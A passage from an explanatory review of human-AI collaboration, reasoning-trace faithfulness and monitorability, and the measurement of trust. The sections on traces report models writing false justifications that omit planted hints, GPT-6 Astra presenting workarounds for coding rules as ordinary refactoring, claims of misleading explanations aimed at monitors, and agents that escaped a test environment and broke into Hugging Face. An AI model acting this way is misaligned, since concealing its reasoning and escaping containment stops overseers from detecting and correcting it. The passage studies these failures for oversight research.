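The second figure is much less certain than the number of papers suggests. Only 54 experiments, with 171 results, had also tested the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model agreed with 90 per cent of the pipeline's decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. Even so, two largely separate bodies of research now suggest that people do better with AI than without it, but that the pair usually does worse than the better of the two alone.

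Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI pairs gained more over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. They consider this comparison exploratory because the experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Even with a larger gain over people alone, a pair can still do worse than the AI alone.

Individual studies show how much the answer depends on the task. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which people and language models predicted how well new ventures would do before anyone knew the outcome. Combining the predictions of the best human expert and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a rank correlation of 0.67 with the results, where 1 is a perfect ordering. This was no improvement on the model alone, and no other pairing of a person with a model did better. But the researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so the experts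 could not challenge the model's predictions or learn from them.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) gives a counterexample from a task of deciding how much stock to order. A standard optimisation program recommended an amount, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. This team scored an average of 0.534 over three versions of the task. When either the person or the language model worked from the program's recommendation without the other, the better score was 0.484. The team's advantage of about 10 per cent was very unlikely to be chance. A person made the final decision here, as in most of the experiments that found losses, so that arrangement does not by itself rule out complementarity.

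### Counting the same evidence twice

On 30 November 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a mathematical framework for predicting when an AI assistant will help (Zewe, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, 2026). According to the announcement, even a very capable assistant won't make people more accurate if they don't realise it is telling them what they already know.

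An AI's advice can make a person's decision worse if she counts the same evidence twice. In an invented example, a doctor thinks there is an even chance that a patient's wrist is broken. The X-ray shows a shadow that is three times as likely to appear if the bone is broken, but the patient moves the wrist easily, which is four times as likely if the bone isn't broken. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so the odds of a fracture are 3 × ¼, or 3 to 4, and the doctor leans against it. Then an AI that has seen only the X-ray reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a fracture. Its report is based on the same shadow, so it gives her no new evidence. If she treats it as new and multiplies by three again, the odds become 9 to 4 and she changes her mind. Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect.

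Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, represent what each party knows as a collection of cues, such as the shadow. More cues make a party more accurate. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each party adds up the logarithms of the odds from its cues, which gives a total of ℓ_H for the human and ℓ_A for the AI. Someone who ignores the overlap completely then decides by the sign of

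ℓ_H + β ℓ_A

where β is her trust in the AI. At β = 1 she takes the AI's evidence at face value, and at β = 0.5 she halves it. An ideal reasoner would adjust both weights for the overlap, and her accuracy would never fall below that of the better party.

The pair, the person alone or the AI alone may be the most accurate when the person neglects the overlap. The table shows the results of Kong and colleagues' formulas for a person who is right 76 per cent of the time when deciding alone and who takes the AI's evidence at face value.

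| Overlap | Person alone is best if the AI's accuracy is | Pair is best if it is | AI alone is best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | up to 96% | above 96% |
| 50% | never | up to 82% | above 82% |
| 90% | below 74% | 74–77% | above 77% |

At high overlap, the pair can do better than either member alone only if the AI is almost exactly as accurate as the person, and even then the gain is small. At low overlap, the pair can beat the AI even when the AI is much more accurate than the person. Making a weak AI more accurate can at first lower the pair's accuracy, because the more cues it shares with the person, the more evidence the person counts twice. The direct harm is small, since double counting never makes the person in the table more than about 1.3 points less accurate than they would be working alone.

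A longer copy of the announcement on WebWire overstates the result by claiming that high overlap and high neglect make the team worse than either party alone. In Kong and colleagues' theorem, a person who neglects the overlap can do worse than the better party alone, but not worse than both. The announcement's example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis is also slightly misleading. In the model, agreement can make her overconfident, which might stop her ordering another test, but it can't change her answer, because adding two totals that favor the same diagnosis still favors that diagnosis. Accuracy falls in cases like the wrist, where the AI disagrees and the repeated evidence outweighs something that only the doctor knows.

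Kong and colleagues then applied the framework to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers.

| Assistant | AI alone | Worker with AI | Estimated overlap |
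|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 13% |

Across both groups, workers improved from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent. Those using GPT-4o still did worse than the model alone, and the Llama group's small lead over its model could easily be chance. Double counting doesn't explain the shortfall. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285), and at that level of trust the formulas predict harm from double counting only if the overlap exceeds 86 per cent. The estimated overlap was far below that, and the data also ruled out complete neglect. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, the university's centre for research on the digital economy, reports that people fail to allow for the correlation between their own information and an AI's, but ChatBench mainly shows people trusting a good AI too little.

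The reported gain of 2.6 points comes from a simulation of more accurate trust in the AI. Wherever a worker's first answer differed from the AI's, Kong and colleagues replaced the worker's final choice with whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. This rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for the real workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 per cent, still below the 88.4 per cent GPT-4o achieved alone. The experiment did not train workers to trust the AI more accurately, so it does not show that they could learn to follow such a rule.

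With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Kong and colleagues' explanation is that the workers could read Llama's response and judge its reasoning, whereas the rule used only two numbers. They proposed this after seeing the result and did not test it. If it is right, reading a mediocre AI's responses helped people tell its good answers from its bad ones, as the hypothesis requires.

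The framework also shows that calibrating a person's trust in the AI can lower accuracy. If the person counts shared evidence twice, giving the AI's evidence less weight partly offsets the mistake, and correcting only their trust removes that offset. Developers can instead reduce the overlap by training an AI to supply information its user lacks. For example, *ComplLLM* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to point out and explain information in the available text that the decision-maker has not used.

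### Dividing the cases

A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the result by handling only the cases where she is more accurate. Suppose an AI is right 98 per cent of the time on the four-fifths of cases where it is confident and 58 per cent of the time on the rest, which makes it right 90 per cent of the time overall. A person who is right 70 per cent of the time on every kind of case would lower accuracy if she replaced the AI entirely, but would raise it to 92.4 per cent if she took over only the uncertain fifth.

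Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied arrangements like this for fact-checking. They found that people respond too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overrate their own judgement than because they distrust the AI. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Once the cases were divided, showing people that prediction added a negligible benefit. In the 2026 meta-analysis, too, experiments that divided a task between people and AI came closer to complementarity or achieved it more often, although the researchers can't say whether the division was the cause.

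Dividing cases well between people and AI requires predicting who will be right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested several rules for choosing between a person's answer and an AI's. On one set of 717 items, unassisted people scored 46.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 53.4 per cent. The best rule for combining Sonnet with people, some of whom had AI assistance, also scored 53.4 per cent. A perfect rule, which always chose the right answer when either had it, would have scored 70.4 per cent. People therefore correctly answered many questions that Sonnet got wrong, but none of the rules selected enough of those answers to beat Sonnet alone. Some were presumably lucky guesses that no rule could have identified, so the 17-point gap overstates the possible gain from better selection.

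## Does a reasoning trace show how the model reached its answer?

A person who reviews an AI's answers can improve on the AI only if she can tell which answers are wrong. A reasoning trace might help her, but its value depends partly on whether the model used the written steps to reach its answer. On hard problems it usually does, because it needs them for the calculation. On easier problems the model can reach its answer without them, and the trace may be a plausible argument that the model didn't use.

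### When the model needs its written steps

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, each building on the results of earlier ones. This limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it has to write down an intermediate result to continue. It can name the capital of France without written steps, but to fit 40 lessons into six classrooms, it has to try arrangements, keep track of the ones that failed and build on the rest, using the trace as its memory.

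A reasoning model may write a trace for both questions, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which trace the model used to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, points out that models also tend to reason in writing when they don't have to. This tendency makes traces more informative, but further training could weaken it.

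Researchers distinguish a trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what determined the answer, from its monitorability, the degree to which a reader can use it to predict or detect what the model does. Suppose the teacher choosing a coach had mentioned that her head teacher preferred the small one, and this remark had led the model to choose it. The trace would be unfaithful because it omits the remark. It would still be fairly monitorable, because a careful reader would see that the model counted 31 people for 30 seats and then assumed this would not be a problem, and she might suspect that something else had influenced its choice.

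Some writers use "monitorability" more broadly. In the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the term covers everything an overseer can examine, including the system's actions.

### Planting a hint

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know something that really did affect the answer. The usual method is to plant it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
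2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They read the traces from those cases and count how many mention the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of hint-caused answer changes for which the reasoning trace mentions the hint. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so a careful researcher corrects for that. In an invented example, a model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions but would have switched on 20 of them without the hint. The hint therefore caused about 180 switches. If 45 traces mention it, the disclosure rate is 45 out of 180, or 25 per cent.

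Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which were not reasoning models, to think step by step. In one set-up, the prompt contained worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

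Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases in which it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out the hint, so a reader could not tell from the trace why the model had chosen the answer.

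Later models appear to do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a hint test on 12 reasoning models. The traces mentioned the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 cases where it influenced the answer.

| Model | 2025 Anthropic study | *Lie to Me* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 74.8% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 39.7% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 56.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.9% |
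| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 89.9% |

DeepSeek R1 appears in both columns, and its rate is nearly twice as high in one as in the other. That suggests that the rate depends heavily on how researchers run the test. One reason is that the result depends on how the judge decides what counts as a mention. When *Lie to Me* replaced its main judge, a Claude Sonnet model, with a two-stage procedure, the average rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The change also reversed the order of two related models. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think had a rate of 81.0 per cent under the Sonnet judge, compared with 56.9 for the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think, but the two-stage procedure gave the larger model 71.9 per cent and the smaller one 80.2.

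Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to judging a trace by whether it mentions the hint. Exame reports that they showed a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures. If the head teacher's preference led the model to look for reasons to ignore the adults, and it wrote those reasons down, the trace would contain part of the process but omit the preference that started it.

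The disclosure rate of 25 per cent applies only to cases in which researchers had planted an influence and it had affected the model's answer, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of all traces are false. But it does show that a reader can't assume the model ignored something just because the trace doesn't mention it.

### Cutting or altering the trace

In a second test, researchers check whether the answer depends on the written steps. They change the text of a trace the model has written, then have the model answer from the changed version.

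Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 24 books and sells 39 books, and a model has to work out how many remain. It writes that 17 × 24 is 408, subtracts 39 and answers 369. A researcher changes 408 to 418 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 379, it used the written figure. If it still answers 369, it may have worked out the result internally and ignored the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. An unchanged answer is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher also reads what the model wrote next.

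In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered models' reasoning traces on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes, reworded the steps, and replaced the whole trace with a row of dots. The dots brought no gain in accuracy, which suggests that the models benefited from what they wrote and not merely from the extra computation. Rewording the steps made little difference to accuracy, so the models were probably not hiding information in their choice of words.

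Dependence on written steps varied greatly by subject. Writing out the steps changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions. On most tasks, the larger models depended less on their traces than a smaller one did. This fits the account of the layers, because a more capable model can do more internally, so a question that is hard for a weaker model may be easy for it.

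The alteration test shows whether the trace affected the answer, which the hint test does not. A model could use every line of its trace and still leave out the hint that prompted its reasoning, or it could mention the hint in a trace that had no effect on the answer.

### What an incomplete trace can reveal

A reasoning trace can be useful for many purposes without fully explaining what caused an answer. An overseer who finds a plan to cheat in a trace can act on it even if the trace omits much else. Korbak and colleagues defended monitoring traces on this ground. They accepted that monitoring would let some misbehaviour through, recommended it alongside other safety methods, and warned that developers could easily lose it through choices made for other reasons.

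METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested the point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suspected that models in earlier tests had so often left hints out of their traces because the hints were simple. A model can follow a remark about a professor without writing anything down. When METR made some hints complicated enough that the model had to work through them to extract the answer, the traces almost always showed that work. This supports the distinction between hard and easy problems, and it is reassuring about elaborate schemes that take planning, but less so about simple influences such as flattery, a stated preference or a stereotype, which need no written steps and which ordinary users bring to conversations all the time.

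OpenAI built a set of tests that measure monitorability directly. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The monitor may have to tell whether a planted hint affected the answer, which steps the model took in solving a mathematics problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the tests, scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

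g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero. One that flags cases at random, with even odds, scores 0.25, and one that flags 80 per cent of real cases and clears 90 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.72.

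A good score doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will improve on the AI. If she used traces to detect wrong answers at those last rates, she would be eight times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. She needs a ninefold ratio when the AI is right 90 per cent of the time.

In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI found that monitors that could read traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and that longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* so that others could run the tests.

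But in at least one case, access to the trace made a monitor worse at catching violations. In a security simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. Exame reports that it missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's published account does not state the number of records or explain the result. A convincing reason in the trace may have led the monitor to excuse actions it would otherwise have flagged. AISI also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. This is only one comparison, but it is evidence against assuming that adding a trace can only help.

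### Whether the words carry meaning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues doubt that a trace necessarily means what it appears to mean. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) argue in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that people wrongly treat traces as "provenance explanations", accounts of where an answer came from. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This rewards any text that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it makes sense to a person.

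An earlier experiment from the same group shows that a model can reach a correct answer without a valid reasoning trace. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. Each training example contained a record of a standard search procedure, followed by the route it had found. The models often wrote a record containing invalid steps and still gave a correct route. The researchers then trained another model on examples in which the record came from an unrelated maze. It solved mazes about as well as a model trained on matching records, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

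The maze experiment shows that a correct answer following a sensible trace doesn't prove that the trace's meaning produced the answer. It doesn't show that the traces of large language models are meaningless. Those models learned from vast amounts of human writing, in which words already carry meaning, whereas the maze models learned only strings of symbols that their trainers supplied.

The monitoring results are also evidence that traces carry meaning. A monitor that reads English detects misbehaviour better from the trace than from the actions, so the words must contain information about what the model is doing. They could do so without causing the behaviour, as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. Kambhampati's group therefore has a strong case that a trace need not record what caused an answer, but their argument gives less support to a reader who concludes that a trace contains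 nothing worth reading.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Explaining Too Much?* that traces are best understood as parts of the user interface, not as a direct view of a model's thinking. In their experiment, they measured how people respond to traces and deliberately did not assess whether the traces were accurate.

### Traces in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that models' reasoning was "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, it released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The company concluded that it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their traces.

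OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter traces that left out evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests.

In a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning trace looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so someone reading only the answers would have learned more from Astra, the newer model. In coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra often described its workaround as an ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment.

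OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without a trace. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Both times are estimates of difficulty. Most people would want to see the working for a 40-minute problem. A model that can solve it internally may still write a trace, but the reader can no longer assume that the model needed those steps.

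OpenAI expects reasoning traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Other parts of training can make models better at controlling what they write in a trace. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

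Press reports that Astra is a looped transformer have raised particular concern about its architecture. This kind of model runs its input through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more calculation between written words. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the precedent worried them more than Astra itself, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning.

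Other developers report similar difficulties. Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, although it still finds the traces legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. AISI's 2 December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than expected. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* also relays an Axios report that some unreleased models have produced misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. The sources are anonymous and give no measurements, so this claim deserves much less weight than the published tests.

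Outsiders can do little to check whether a reasoning trace shows how the model reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for a trace to be useful in monitoring. The model must write a trace and need it for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must match the actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the trace must reveal more than the model's actions do. The paper's audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that no company reported on all five conditions, although each condition was covered by at least one company. Most of the figures they reported come from their own private tests.

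Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily restricted even AISI, an official tester, asking it to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model computes intermediate results in each layer, in the form of long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can sometimes use these to find out how the model reached an answer without relying on anything it wrote.

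In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation with its explanation of how it added 36 and 59. One path through the model's layers estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. The model's explanation instead described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the one it had used.

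In another case, a user posed a calculation with a cosine that the model could not work out internally, and mentioned having got 4. Before answering, the model wrote out steps that arrived at 4. The steps looked like arithmetic done in the usual order, but the model's activations showed that it had started from the user's answer and worked backwards to an intermediate figure that would lead there. The hint test can reveal that an influence went unmentioned, but the activations also showed how it had entered the calculation.

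Developers have begun to use a simpler form of this. OpenAI's monitoring system starts with activation probes, small detectors for particular patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine the reasoning and the actions, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI ran the new system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI designed the system after the incident, and it combines several kinds of evidence, so the replay can't show how much the probes contributed.

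None of this yet helps the teacher with her coach. The companies that host the leading models don't give customers access to activations, and someone who runs an open-weight model would need considerable expertise to interpret them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A probe takes less computing power to run, but it detects only the pattern its makers chose in advance. It might detect signs of deception in general, but it would not show the teacher that the model had left out three adults.

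### What a designer may assume

A designer can treat a trace as evidence about the answer, but not as a record of how the model reached it. How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. To check that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, for example, she can verify each division in the trace. The argument is valid whether or not the model relied on it, so faithfulness hardly matters here, provided that the trace contains a complete argument and the user can follow it.

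A reasoning trace may omit something that influenced the model's decision, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why the model made it. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and the trace for a rejected applicant discusses income and debts. Every statement in the trace may be true, and the model may still have responded to the applicant's postcode. Reading more traces would not settle whether it did, but the bank could submit the same application with a different postcode and see whether the decision changes. This applies the logic of the hint test, in which researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's answer changes, to a working product.

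A trace is also more useful for raising doubts than for removing them. An unjustified assumption or a failed calculation in the trace is a good reason to check the answer. A trace with no visible flaws is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the model may have left out what led to it. That evidence gets weaker as models need written steps less to reach their answers.

Most users see only a summary of the trace, written by a second model that leaves some of it out. Suppose a model's traces mention a planted hint in 70 per cent of the cases where it affects the answer, and the summaries keep 80 per cent of those mentions. A reader of the summaries would learn of the hint in 56 per cent of those cases. The 80 per cent is invented, and the disclosure rates that researchers have measured on full traces don't show how many mentions summaries keep. A designer who intends to show people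 summaries should therefore test the model with planted hints and count how often the summaries mention them.

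## What is well-placed trust, and how is it measured?

Someone who has read an AI's reasoning may feel more confident in the AI, follow its answers more often, or both, but neither change makes the answers better. Trust is the person's attitude towards the AI, while reliance is acting on what the AI produces. Trustworthiness is the AI's capacity to do what the person is counting on it to do. Trust is well placed when it matches trustworthiness.

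In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it if she has no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit.

People misuse a system when their trust in it exceeds its capabilities. When the automatic navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers. Calibrated trust avoids both mistakes because it matches what the system can do.

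A person can trust an AI to the right degree on average and still not know which of its answers to accept. Lee and See therefore also consider resolution (how much trust changes when the system's capability changes) and specificity (how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment). The teacher booking a coach would show high specificity if she trusted the AI to compare prices but not to know who was travelling.

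### Trusting and merely relying

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that to trust people is to rely on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting only on his habits. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may have to keep buying there, but they do so anxiously. On Baier's account, people merely rely on a calculator, and the same is true of a language model unless it has a will that could be good or ill.

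Other philosophers think this is too narrow. Onora O'Neill observes that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism alone. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people can even trust objects. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold. This kind of trust is a general disposition not to question something, and it lets people make outside things part of how they think and act. It closely resembles the automatic endorsement that Clark and Chalmers required before a notebook could count as part of someone's mind.

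The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes that, beyond some point, the more people monitor someone, the less they trust that person. So a user who carefully checks an AI's traces has less of Nguyen's kind of trust, even if she catches every error.

### Trust in a specific commitment

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) offers a definition that suits AI better. A user trusts an AI if they believe it can keep to a particular contract and accept the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever the user is counting on, such as correct answers, privacy or equal treatment of people of different races. An AI may keep one contract and break another, so it makes little sense to ask whether someone trusts an AI without saying what they trust it to do. Baier had made a similar point about people, using the example of a babysitter who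 decides to paint the nursery purple. However kind her motives, she has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents entrusted her only with the child.

Whether trust is well placed depends on more than how often a model is correct. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time but errs in a pattern. Suppose it assesses equal numbers of salaried and self-employed loan applicants, and is right about 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Nobody should trust it in general, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can accept its verdicts on salaried applicants, reverse the others, and be right 90 per cent of the time. Her trust rests on her ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, which is more useful to her than its average accuracy.

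Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a diagnostic system is right nine times out of ten, and two doctors trust it to be right that often. The first has checked its answers against later test results, while the second trusts it because she likes its polished screens. If an update makes the system worse, the first doctor will trust it less as long as she keeps checking, but the second doctor's trust will stay the same. Before the update, the second doctor's trust was calibrated but not warranted, because it matched the system's accuracy only by luck.

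Warranted trust can come from a track record, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. It can also come from seeing how the AI reasons, if the user understands the real process and it matches her existing idea of good reasoning. A clear argument in organic chemistry gives a layperson no grounds for trust if she can't assess it. And because a reasoning trace may omit what determined the answer, a user can't be sure from the trace alone that she has seen the real process. Readable reasoning therefore supplements a track record but can't replace one.

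### What a symbiotic system needs

A person can benefit from working closely with an AI that has no good will towards her. She needs to rely on its right answers and not on its wrong ones. Her attitude matters because it guides what she does when she can't check. But she can't question everything. A programmer who examined every step of a coding agent's work would lose much of the time the agent saved. The unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes is useful for contracts that the AI has a good record of keeping, as long as she starts questioning again when the record is poor or a mistake would be serious.

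So warranted trust in specific contracts is the kind of trust that best suits human-AI symbiosis. For the hypothesis about readable reasoning, the most important contract is that the answer the user sees is correct.

### Counting what people accept

In a typical experiment, an AI answers a series of questions and a person accepts or rejects each answer. Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge whether each answer was correct, which comes to much the same thing. Researchers can calculate four measures from these choices:

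| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Answers accepted ÷ all answers |
| Acceptance of right answers | Right answers accepted ÷ all right answers |
| Rejection of wrong answers | Wrong answers rejected ÷ all wrong answers |
| False trust | Wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted |

The agreement rate doesn't measure whether the AI was right. It can also overstate reliance, because a person who would have given the same answer without help counts as agreeing. Researchers can correct for this if they record each person's answer before showing them the AI's.

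False trust is the share of the answers a person accepted that were wrong. Someone could score zero by accepting one right answer and rejecting all the others, right or wrong, so Palod and colleagues report false trust together with measures of how well people separate right answers from wrong ones. False trust also depends on the AI's accuracy. A person who accepts 60 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones has a false trust of 18 per cent if the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, but 33 per cent if it is right half the time. Figures from experiments with AI systems of different accuracy are therefore not comparable.

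### One hundred answers

Suppose an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right. A reviewer accepts each answer or switches to the other option. She works with three interfaces, on equally difficult sets of questions. Interface A shows only the answer, B adds a fluent explanation, and C adds something that helps her find mistakes. Afterwards she rates her trust in the AI from 1 to 5. All the numbers are invented.

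| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 42 | 49 | 49 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Questionnaire trust | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Agreement rate | 51% | 61% | 52% |
| Acceptance of right answers | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Rejection of wrong answers | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| False trust | 18% | 20% | 6% |
| Team accuracy | 63% | 67% | 76% |

The reviewer was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with interface B than with A, although she trusted the AI more, agreed with it more often and got four more questions right. With A, she accepted 60 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. The explanation in B made her more likely to accept any answer, so she accepted 70 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which is the same gap.

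Her accuracy rose anyway because the AI is usually right. If A is the AI's accuracy and she accepts an extra share d of both its right and its wrong answers, then

Change in team accuracy = Ad − (1 − A)d = (2A − 1)d

With A = 0.7 and d = 0.1, the change is 0.04, or four questions in 100. If she accepted everything without reading it, she would score 70, which is better than she did with either A or B. The same extra acceptance would not change her score if the AI were right half the time, and would lower it if the AI were right less often. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, so indiscriminate acceptance could not raise accuracy. This design makes it easier to see whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it is less informative about how people would do with an AI that is usually right.

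With interface C, the reviewer agrees with the AI less often than with B and reports no more trust on the questionnaire than with A. Yet C is the only interface with which she does better than the AI alone, because she accepts as many right answers as with B but only three wrong ones.

A reviewer should not aim for an agreement rate that matches the AI's accuracy either. If she accepted 70 of the 100 answers at random, she would on average accept 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and correct the other nine wrong ones. She would score 58, even though she relied on the AI as often as it was right.

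### Measuring people's confidence in their own answers

Some measures concern how well people judge their own performance with the AI's help. Overestimation is the simplest:

Overestimation = estimated score − actual score

To get the estimate, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many of ten problems they thought they had solved correctly using the AI. This measure can improve without the person learning anything about herself. If the reviewer guesses that she got 80 questions right with A and also with B, her overestimation falls from 17 to 13 only because her actual score went up.

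The Brier score uses her confidence in each answer:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

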